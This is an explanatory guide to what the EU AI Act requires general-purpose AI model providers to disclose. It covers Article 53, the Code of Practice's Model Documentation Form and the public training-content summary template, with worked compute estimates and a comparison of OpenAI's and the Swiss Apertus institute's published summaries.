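# What the EU AI Act makes general-purpose AI providers disclose: the Code of Practice, the Model Documentation Form and the training-data summary

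## What providers must document, for whom and by when

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of the Act covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications, with stricter rules for riskier uses. According to *AI Act*, a page by the European Commission, the EU's executive, the law bans nine practices, including social scoring. It regulates "high-risk" uses such as marking exams or screening job applicants, and imposes much lighter requirements on most other systems.

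A general-purpose AI model does not fit that scheme well. The same model may be used in a homework helper, a bank's customer service and a hospital's note-taking software, and its developer may not know about any of them. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for companies that supply such models, which mainly requires paperwork from most of them. One reason for the paperwork, given in Recital 101 of the Act's explanatory preamble, is that companies building products on somebody else's model need to understand it well, both to make the product work and to meet their own legal duties. The other is that the text, images and video used in training may be protected by copyright.

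### Which models, and which companies

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping that have not yet reached the market. It includes no measure of "significant generality", so in July 2025 the European Commission supplied a measurable criterion in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

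The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The number of operations, called training compute, is useful because it combines the model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure that a provider can estimate. According to the Commission, training a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 operations. The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation because it had decided that the smaller models among its first reference examples, built by academic groups and research non-profits, were not typical of what the Act should cover.

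The threshold is only an indicator, and there can be exceptions on either side of it. The guidelines give the example of a model that took 10^24 operations to train but only transcribes speech. It exceeds the threshold but is not a general-purpose model. A weather model trained with as much compute would not meet the test either, because it generates no language, images or video. An unusually versatile model below 10^23 would count as general-purpose. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that departs from them would be wise to record its reasons.

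The Act defines a provider as any person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, "whether for payment or free of charge" (artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the definition beside *Article 91*). A developer that sells a system built on its own model also places the model on the market, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers* by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

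Many European businesses instead adapt an existing model. Under another indicative threshold in the guidelines, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, in The Stack, quoted a Commission spokesperson who said that firms making a small modification "should not be unduly burdened". A company above the threshold must document only its modification, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains. The threshold does not apply to the original developer, whose later fine-tuning counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

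### The four duties in Article 53

The duties stand in Article 53(1), which the Commission publishes in its current form on its AI Act Service Desk.

Point (a) requires technical documentation of how the provider trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. Annex XI sets the minimum content, scaled to the model's size and risk profile. Its opening items, which DATUREX reprints in *Annex XI*, are easy to fill in: the intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date and means of distribution, architecture and number of parameters, form of inputs and outputs, and licence. The remaining items take more work. The provider must explain its main design choices and training methods, and describe where the data came from, how it selected and cleaned them, how many data points there were and how it looked for bias. It must also state the compute and time used for training, and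 the known or estimated energy consumption. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.

The documentation under point (b) is for downstream providers, including those that "intend to integrate" the model but have not yet bought anything. Annex XII repeats much of Annex XI and adds technical details such as the maximum input length, the software versions the model needs, and how it interacts with outside hardware and software. It does not require energy use or training compute to be disclosed. The model's provider may protect its trade secrets, but the documentation must still give downstream providers a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to comply with the Act. The two annexes overlap so much that one form can serve both, and the Code of Practice supplies one.

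Point (c) requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under Article 4(3) of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, rightsholders can opt their works out of text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis on which model training relies. Under its policy, the provider must identify and respect these opt-outs, using "state-of-the-art technologies" where needed. Article 53 does not require the provider to publish the policy.

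Point (d) requires the provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, using the AI Office's template.

| Duty | Who sees the result | Does open-source release lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Technical documentation (Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
| (b) Information for downstream providers (Annex XII) | Companies that build on the model or plan to | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
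| (c) Copyright policy | The provider itself; the AI Office if it asks | No |
| (d) Public training summary | Everyone | No |

Authorities that receive documents under Article 53 must keep them confidential under Article 78, which protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). That site dates the article from August 2026, but Article 113, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, lists it among the provisions that have applied since 2 August 2025. Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to be frank with the regulator, but it limits what everyone else can find out. A novelist who suspects that a model was trained on her books can read the public summary, but Article 53 gives her no right to read the file on the model's training data, even though that file may contain the answer.

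### Open-source models and the most capable ones

Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from points (a) and (b). To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the parameters, including the weights (the values that training produces), and information on the architecture and on how to use the model. The Commission's guidelines add that the provider may not make money from the model. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, making money includes charging commercial users under a dual licence, and collecting personal data in return for access unless the data are used only for security. So a model called "open" because its weights are free to download may well not qualify.

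The exemption sensibly leaves points (c) and (d) in force. Anyone can study an open model's architecture and run their own tests on it, so a private file for the regulator is less necessary. But nobody can read the training data off the weights, and a rightsholder can't tell from an open release whether the developer respected an opt-out.

No part of the exemption applies to a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a hundred times the indicator for a general-purpose model. The guidelines describe a procedure for contesting the classification, and the Commission can also designate models on other criteria. Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the models against cyberattack. They must also notify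 the Commission, according to its fact page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

### A worked example

Apertus 70B is a Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters. The title of its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), presents the Apertus models as both open and compliant. To find out which duties apply, start with compute. For a model of this kind the usual estimate is six operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Two of the six go on running the text through the model and four on working out how to correct it. Taking the training data at about 15 trillion tokens:

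6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

This is 63 times the 10^23 indicator, and the model generates text, so it is almost certainly a general-purpose model. It is also below 10^25, so the presumption of systemic risk does not apply. Both conclusions would hold even if the token count were quite inaccurate. The model would drop below the lower threshold only with fewer than about 240 billion tokens, and would cross the upper one only with more than about 24 trillion. A provider nearer to 10^25 would have to be more careful. The Act counts cumulative compute, so the total includes later rounds of training. The annex to the guidelines also describes how to estimate compute from the hardware.

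The provider owes only a copyright policy and a public training summary if the licence and the published material meet the conditions of Article 53(2) and nobody charges for the model. Otherwise, it owes all four items. This applies once the model is on the EU market, even though Switzerland is outside the EU.

If a hospital fine-tunes all of Apertus 70B on a billion tokens of its own notes, the same formula gives 4.2 × 10^20 operations, one fifteen-thousandth of the original training compute. To reach a third of the original, the hospital would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens. It is therefore not a provider of a general-purpose model, and hardly any firm that only adapts one will be.

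### The timetable

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market on or after that date. Apertus, released in September 2025, therefore had no grace period. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the Commission confirms in an FAQ on its Service Desk. The Commission could not fine providers in the first year, because Article 113 delayed the article on fines. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. In *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out the date for each model separately and document the basis for it, which can be difficult when models in the same family were released both before and after August 2025.

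In 2026 the EU delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but left model providers' documentation duties, deadlines and fines unchanged. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, moved the high-risk rules to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Under the same law, the Commission now publishes its assessment of whether a code of practice is adequate and can no longer approve one by a formal implementing act. The AI Office also gained a wider role over AI systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider. Its powers over those systems include on-site inspections and daily penalties, but its powers over the models themselves are still those in Articles 91 to 93.

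### What the AI Office can do

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation a provider has drawn up, plus any further information it needs to judge compliance. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, the information it wants, the deadline, and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. A provider may let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they send.

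If the documents are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Office can bring in independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, without first finding the documents insufficient. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with Article 53, to reduce a serious systemic risk identified in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

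In a Commission FAQ on the August 2026 change, the AI Office says it intends to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and use its formal powers only if those fail. Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those that don't must show it by other adequate means.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules, failed to answer a request for information, answered one misleadingly, refused access for an evaluation, or ignored a measure under Article 93. A provider with complete documentation can therefore still be fined for how it responds to the Commission's requests. The Commission must give the provider a hearing before imposing a fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel,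 reduce or increase the fine.

The two amounts, 3% of turnover and 15 million euros, are equal at a turnover of 500 million euros. A company with a turnover of 10 billion faces a maximum fine of 300 million, while one with a turnover of 5 million faces, on paper, a maximum of three times its annual turnover. For AI systems, the Act caps fines on smaller firms at the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, has no such clause, so only the general requirement of proportionality protects a small laboratory that releases an open model and forgets to publish the training-data summary.

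## Completing the Model Documentation Form and deciding whether to sign the Code

A provider that must prepare documents under points (a) and (b) can design its own or follow the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The transparency and copyright chapters are for providers of any general-purpose model, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

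Computer scientists Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani led the transparency working group as co-chair and vice-chair. Their text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, contains one commitment, to document the model, and three measures for carrying it out.

### The three measures

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must have the documentation ready when it places the model on the market. It can use the Model Documentation Form or another format that records at least the same information. When the information changes, for instance because of a new model version, the signatory updates the documentation and keeps the older versions until ten years after the model went on the market. For Apertus 70B, that would be September 2035. Oliver and Bommasani's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal,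 so a company that sold a model for six years would have had to keep its files for sixteen.

Under Measure 1.2, the signatory publishes contact details, normally on its website, through which the AI Office and downstream providers can ask for information. The AI Office sets a deadline in each of its requests. Downstream providers receive the documentation meant for them without asking, and can request more if they need it to understand what the model can do in their product or to comply with the Act. The signatory must answer these requests for more information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. In the March draft, signatories promised only to act "in a timely manner". A downstream provider that gets no answer can now complain through a dedicated AI Office channel, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

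Measure 1.3 is much less detailed. Signatories check the documentation for quality and integrity, retain it as evidence of compliance, and protect it from unintended alteration. The chapter specifies no standard for this. A sensible minimum would be to record who changed each entry and when, and keep the log, invoice or calculation behind every number. The Commission can fine a provider for a misleading answer, so someone at the company should be able to reconstruct a figure years after the engineer who supplied it has left.

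### The form, block by block

The *Model Documentation Form* has eight blocks of fields. Crosses beside each field show whether it is intended for the AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers or some combination of them. The recommended lengths of the written answers add up to only about 3,000 words. Most of the work is finding the facts, which may be spread across a research team, a legal department and a cloud supplier.

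The form starts with general information: the provider's legal name, the model's name and versions, its first release date, its EU market date, and any earlier general-purpose model the provider adapted it from. All three recipients get this information. The EU market date needs care because it determines whether the provider has until August 2027 to bring the model into compliance. Only the authorities get evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash (a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them).

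In the block on model properties, the provider describes the architecture in about 20 words and gives the number of parameters, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and their maximum sizes. The provider also explains its main design choices to the authorities in about 100 words.

The provider writes two versions of some entries on distribution and licences, one for the authorities and one for downstream providers. The authorities get a link to the licence and a list of the channels through which the model has reached the EU market, with the level of access each one gives. Downstream providers get the type of licence and a list of the channels open to them. The AI Office and downstream providers, but not national authorities, also get a list of any extra material the provider offers, such as training code.

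The form's section on use is mostly for companies building products with the model. It contains the acceptable use policy, the intended or restricted uses, and the kinds of system into which a customer can or should not build the model. All recipients get this information, but only downstream providers get the three fields on the technical means of integration, the required hardware and the required software.

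After that, most of the crosses are in the authorities' columns. Only the authorities receive the account of the training process, with about 400 words on methods and 200 on the reasons for the main choices. In the data block, downstream providers get the type of data, the broad categories of source, and a description of how the model's provider cleaned and processed the data. Only the authorities are told how the provider obtained and selected the data, how much there was, which languages and subjects it covered, and what checks the provider made for illegal content, personal data and bias. The last two blocks, on computing resources and energy, also go only to the authorities.

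Because of this division, a company that builds a tool for screening job applicants does not automatically receive the form's answer on how the model's developer looked for bias, even though it has an obvious interest in knowing. It has to ask under Measure 1.2 and argue that it needs the information to understand the model or to meet its own duties. It is better off asking before it chooses the model.

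The form has no field for evaluation results, although Article 53(1)(a) mentions them. The March draft had a separate block on evaluation and adversarial testing for models with systemic risk, but the final text leaves that material to Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter. A provider of a model without systemic risk should still keep its test results with the form.

Authorities receive the information in their columns of the form only on request. The AI Office must make a reasoned request for specific items. A national authority has to go through the AI Office, typically because it is investigating a high-risk system that one company built on another company's model. The form limits requests to items "strictly necessary" for the task at hand. The March draft of Measure 1.2 used the same phrase, but the final version requires only that items be "necessary" and also expressly covers "any additional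 information". A provider is therefore unlikely to succeed by objecting that a question falls outside the form, and Article 91 gives the Commission the power to ask for such information in any case.

### How the detail differs by recipient

Apertus 70B shows how this works in practice. Its developers may not owe the form at all, because of the open-source exemption, but suppose they do. With the round figures behind the earlier compute estimate, some of the entries would look like this:

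| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.0 × 10^10 | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
| Source of the data | Ticked categories and a description of about 300 words | The same | Ticked categories |
| Amount of training data | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens | Nothing |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 operations | 10^24 operations | Nothing |
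| Energy used for training | 4.4 × 10^3 MWh (illustrative) | The same | Nothing |

Giving parameters as a range hides nothing about Apertus 70B, which includes its size in its name. But the top range is "more than one trillion", so a customer cannot tell from the form whether a large closed model has two trillion parameters or ten.

National authorities get compute only to its order of magnitude, so the provider has to be careful about rounding. The exponent of 6.3 × 10^24 is 24, but the nearest power of ten is 10^25, which is the threshold for systemic risk. The form does not specify which convention to use. Its example is 10^24, and a provider in this position should write the same and explain the choice in the methodology field. The order-of-magnitude entry was added after the March draft, which had only one compute entry, to two significant figures.

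The provider ticks whichever of six data sources apply: web crawling, publicly available datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data, and data collected by other means. A provider of an open model might tick "publicly available datasets" without telling its customers which ones. The AI Office and national authorities also learn how the provider selected the material and, where a third party supplied it, how the provider obtained the rights. The final form leaves out a question in the March draft about which products and services any user data came from.

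The energy figure in the table is an illustration, not a measurement. The form lets a provider estimate energy from computing resources when it has no meter reading. Suppose each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and drew one kilowatt, cooling included. Then:

6.3 × 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 4.4 million chip-hours

At one kilowatt per chip, that makes 4.4 million kilowatt-hours, or 4,400 megawatt-hours. The provider would report the number and explain the method in about 100 words. If its cloud supplier withheld the facts needed for even a rough estimate, it could enter "N/A" and state what was missing.

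The provider reports the number of operations in a benchmark task instead of the energy the model consumes in everyday use, because that energy also depends on whose hardware runs the model. Producing 100,000 tokens with a model of this size takes about 1.4 × 10^16 operations, at two per parameter per token. A downstream provider that wants to calculate its own product's footprint receives neither figure through the form.

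### Publication is optional

Nobody outside these three groups has a right to the form. Oliver and Bommasani wrote that signatories "are encouraged to consider whether the documented information can be disclosed" to the public, in whole or in part. This is weaker than encouraging them to publish it. The March draft used the same wording, so the last months of drafting did not weaken it.

The safety and security chapter goes further, requiring developers of models with systemic risk to assess, reduce and report risks throughout a model's life, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Its signatories write a general safety framework and a report on each model, and they publish summaries of these where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken their safeguards.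 In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes as its public summary under the Code (OpenAI, 2026). The document also serves as the safety framework that a California law requires. It describes how OpenAI manages risk in general, so it does not replace a published report on a particular model.

### What signing gives a provider

A senior executive can sign the Code at any time by sending a form to the AI Office, and can withdraw just as freely. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the Code. It said it would treat early signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. It also promises signatories greater predictability and less administrative work. Signatories sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply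 the Code, which may be useful to a company with views on what "necessary" means.

Signing the Code isn't a safe harbour. According to the chapter's objectives, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents even though both have signed, as Uuk (2026) reported in November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

A company that does not sign the Code has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. For the documentation, the obvious way to do this is to go through the form field by field, note where the company has recorded the same information, and give a legal reason for anything it has left out. This involves most of the work of completing the form. The Commission also warns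 that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because it will know less about how they comply.

How much this warning matters depends partly on the AI Office's staffing. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the Office had 145 people, 34 of them in regulation and compliance. It nonetheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers that the Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be meeting the substance of all three of its chapters by other means.

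More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the Commission had approached developers that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. By that account, failure to sign the Code was not the reason developers received the copyright questions.

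A provider can also sign one chapter without signing another, but it loses the benefits of any chapter it doesn't sign. I see little reason for a small company with a closed model to refuse the transparency chapter, because the annexes require nearly all the same information.

The case for signing the Code is weaker if a model qualifies for the open-source exemption, because the Transparency chapter's measures do not apply to it and only the Copyright chapter would make much difference.

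### Who has signed, and who has not

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other 14 are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the first list, in August 2025, had about 26 names. The Commission's page has no explanation for the difference. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Swiss institutions behind Apertus are not on the list.

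Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, cited "legal uncertainties" and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The transparency chapter slightly supports the second complaint, because it adds a 14-day deadline and a ten-year retention period that are not in Article 53. Both additions are modest, and a fixed deadline arguably leaves a company less uncertain than a duty with no deadline. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger, since a signatory can follow the Code and still turn out to have broken the Act. But a company that doesn't sign faces the same risk, without an agreed standard for judging its compliance. The Commission's position is that companies like Meta may decline the voluntary Code but must then prove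 some other way that they comply with the Act.

Some companies that signed had similar worries. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. The form's columns partly address the concern about trade secrets, because the details a competitor would most like to see go only to authorities with a duty of confidentiality. OpenAI has been more positive, and in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* it presents the Code as building on its existing practices, such as testing models before release and publishing system cards.

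xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions an over-reach and said that other parts of the Code would harm innovation. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Because those duties are covered in separate chapters, xAI could have rejected the copyright chapter and still signed the transparency chapter, which contains the Model Documentation Form. Both xAI and Meta have published training-data summaries, which the Act requires whether or not a provider signs the Code.

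Neither company had changed its position by September 2026. Meta has signed a different EU code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, as De Biase (2026) reported on 1 August in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*. Chinese model developers did not sign that code, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The article says they face both the cost of complying in Europe and the possibility that China will restrict exports of their most advanced models. The same pressures may help explain why none of them has signed the general-purpose Code.

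## Writing the public summary of training content

The last of the four duties is the public summary of training data. Every provider must write it on the official template of 24 July 2025, whether or not it has signed the Code, as the European Commission confirms in its FAQ.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the template and 34 paragraphs of guidance. Both rest on Recital 107 of the Act, under which the summary is meant to help people with a legitimate interest, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights. The Commission reads "legitimate interest" broadly, including people whose personal data may have been used to train a model, businesses that want to know how diverse the data are, and researchers studying a model's risks.

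Under Recital 107 of the AI Act, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A provider therefore has to cover every kind of source at every stage of training, including the final fine-tuning, but does not have to list individual works. The AI Office will not check for individual works either, so a novelist cannot ask it to find out whether her book is in the data.

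The Commission varied the required amount of detail by source to protect trade secrets. Providers disclose most about public datasets, which anyone can already see, and least about licensed data, on the ground that the rightsholders are parties to the contracts. That reasoning is weaker when a publisher or collecting society signed on an author's behalf. Providers do not have to reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

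Two summaries show how differently providers fill in the same template. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model reached the EU market. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated 17 July, covers Apertus 1.5, the successor to the Swiss model in the earlier examples.

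### The model and the size of its training data

The provider first identifies itself, the model and any earlier model it modified, and gives the date of release in the EU. Providers outside the EU also name their authorised representative there. OpenAI responds through its Irish subsidiary, so it does not need one. The Swiss institute left the template's instruction in that field and did not say whether it needs a representative.

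Next, the provider ticks a size band for each type of data, measured after filtering.

| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion | Highest | Highest |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion | Highest | Middle |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million | Highest | Middle |
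| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million | Highest | None |

The text bands now hardly distinguish models. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compared 11 models in July 2026 and found six in the highest band, five in the middle and none in the lowest. The highest band included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion parameters.

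This happens because developers now train small models on enormous amounts of text. By the usual formula, training a three-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^23 operations, less than twice the Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model. A model at the systemic-risk threshold takes more than 50 times as many operations but can fall in the same band. The lowest band is nearly useless because a language model would need about 17 trillion parameters to reach 10^23 operations on a billion tokens, unless its developer trained it on the same text many times.

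A provider can add its own figure. The Swiss institute added "17 trillion tokens", while OpenAI only ticked the box. Any provider that has completed the Model Documentation Form already has this number.

The provider also describes the type of content. The template suggests categories such as fiction, press publications and social media comments. OpenAI lists "general web content, reference materials, technical documentation, source code, and other text", so a novelist can't tell whether "other text" includes novels. The Swiss description, public text "derived mainly from web documents", also leaves unclear whether novels are included.

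OpenAI describes its training data as multilingual, with strong English coverage and substantial representation of the EU's official languages. The Swiss institute reports more than 1,000 languages and links to the datasets that supplied them, so readers can look up how much Estonian, for example, those datasets contain.

### Public datasets

A provider must name each large public dataset and link to it. A dataset is "public" if a third party compiled it and anyone can download it for free, though the works in it may be under copyright. It is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public training data of any one type. The provider measures a dataset's size after filtering and may not split the dataset to get below the limit. Smaller datasets need only a general description.

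The training data of the first Apertus model illustrate the limit. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes of the datasets, which together contain 8.6 trillion tokens. If these were all the public text, the limit would be about 259 billion tokens. Two web collections, FineWeb-Edu with 4.8 trillion tokens and FineWeb-2 with 3.6 trillion, would be far above it. StarCoder, a collection of computer code with 235 billion tokens, would be just below it, and the Project Gutenberg books, which are part of an entry of only 2 billion, would be far below it.

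This is a serious gap for novelists. A provider that uses 10 trillion tokens of public text can leave any dataset of up to 300 billion tokens unnamed, which is enough for more than two million novels at roughly 130,000 tokens each.

The only dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages published in dated snapshots. OpenAI doesn't link to it, say which snapshots it used or explain how it selected pages. The template requires a link to each large dataset and, if the provider used only part of one, a general explanation of how it chose that part. A news publisher can check whether Common Crawl holds its pages, but can't tell which years of its articles OpenAI took or which pages remained after filtering.

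OpenAI also ticks images, audio and video under public datasets without naming any datasets for them. The 3% test applies to each type separately, so this answer can be complete only if OpenAI used at least 34 public datasets of each type, since with 33 or fewer at least one would exceed 3%. OpenAI may have used that many, but a regulator could reasonably ask. For the remaining datasets, OpenAI describes broad collections from "public repositories, online platforms, and specialized websites". It had already used the same paragraph for GPT-5.2, so readers can't tell whether anything changed.

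The Swiss institute names and links to 18 large datasets, six each for text, audio and images. It also gives their licences and points to a full list of the smaller ones. A novelist can follow the links to the data, though she would need technical help. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues used a Swiss supercomputer to build a searchable index of 8.6 trillion of the first model's 15.2 trillion tokens, and they published their code. Someone with similar resources could search for a sentence from her novel. A search that found nothing would not prove that the book was absent, because the index leaves out almost half of the tokens.

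Such detail also lets outsiders find mistakes. The institute states that it excluded data under "sharealike" licences, which require users to release adapted works on the same terms. Yet it lists one speech collection under "CC-BY-SA / CC-BY", and CC-BY-SA is a sharealike licence. For two other datasets the institute notes that it used only the compliant parts, but it does not say so for this one.

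### Licensed and other private data

A provider states whether it used data licensed commercially from rightsholders or their representatives and ticks the types of data, but doesn't name the licensors. For other private datasets, such as those from data brokers, it must list the main ones if their use is publicly known and otherwise describe their content in general terms.

The template offers two boxes for the licensing question. OpenAI added a third, "Other", and ticked that. It explains that its partnerships "may include" the right to display a partner's content in its products, access to non-public archives, or both. Elsewhere in the summary, it says it trained GPT-6 Astra partly on "data accessed through partnerships". A news publisher negotiating with OpenAI could not tell from this answer whether other publishers have sold training rights or only display rights. Even a "yes" would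 have given the publisher little information. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a company that trained mostly on licensed data ticks the same box as one that used a single licensed collection.

OpenAI also answers yes to the question about other private data, which it describes as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". The template requires providers to state the nature of the content, such as whether it includes personal data or copyrighted works, and its languages where applicable. OpenAI does neither. The Swiss institute answers no to both questions, so a novelist who trusts those answers can conclude that it made no private deal for her books.

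### Crawled websites

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. Providers that ran one, or had one run for them, must give its name, purpose and behaviour, the period of collection, and a comprehensive description of the kinds of site it visited. They must also list the top 10% of domain names they crawled, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

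A large company that crawled two million domains would therefore list 200,000, while a small firm that crawled the same number would list 1,000. The 1,000-domain limit applies to small firms that crawled more than 20,000 domains. Those that crawled fewer would list 5% of them, so a firm that crawled 8,000 would list 400.

The list of domains covers only the provider's own crawling. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a company that took all its web text from there would not have to publish a list. Entries give only the domain name, in the form "example.com", so a novelist who posts her stories on a large blogging platform would at best find the platform on the list.

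OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and states that it is designed to obey robots.txt, the file in which a website sets out which crawlers may visit it, and is not designed to get around paywalls or captchas. Naming the crawler is useful to a news publisher, which now knows which one to block. The stated collection period, roughly March 2013 to May 2026, is harder to interpret because OpenAI was founded only in 2015, so the early material cannot come from its own crawling.

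OpenAI describes kinds of website where it should list domains: academic and technical repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community and general-interest sites, and "region-specific portals". The publisher can't look up its own domain, and newspapers aren't included even as a category. A novelist might notice the document-sharing services, since people upload books to them, but she can't tell which services OpenAI means.

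The template's instructions call for "listing the top 10 %" and suggest a downloadable file. OpenAI could point out that the explanatory notice twice refers to a list of domains in "summarised narrative form", but that is a weak defence given the template's own wording. The notice also recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they crawled a domain that is not on the list. Providers don't have to answer, but asking is probably the publisher's best next step.

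The Swiss summary is worse here. The institute ticked "yes" for crawlers but gave no name, period or domains, as the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) noted in August. The tick may be a mistake, because the institute says its data came from datasets that others compiled, and it reported no crawler of its own for the first Apertus. The lab's later overview, *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), rates the summary higher, so the institute may also have corrected the entry since. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) advises providers to state when a field does not apply, since readers can't interpret a blank.

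### User data and synthetic data

The provider states whether it trained the model on users' interactions with "the AI model", such as prompts, and whether it used user data from its other products and services. If it used data from other products, it describes those products.

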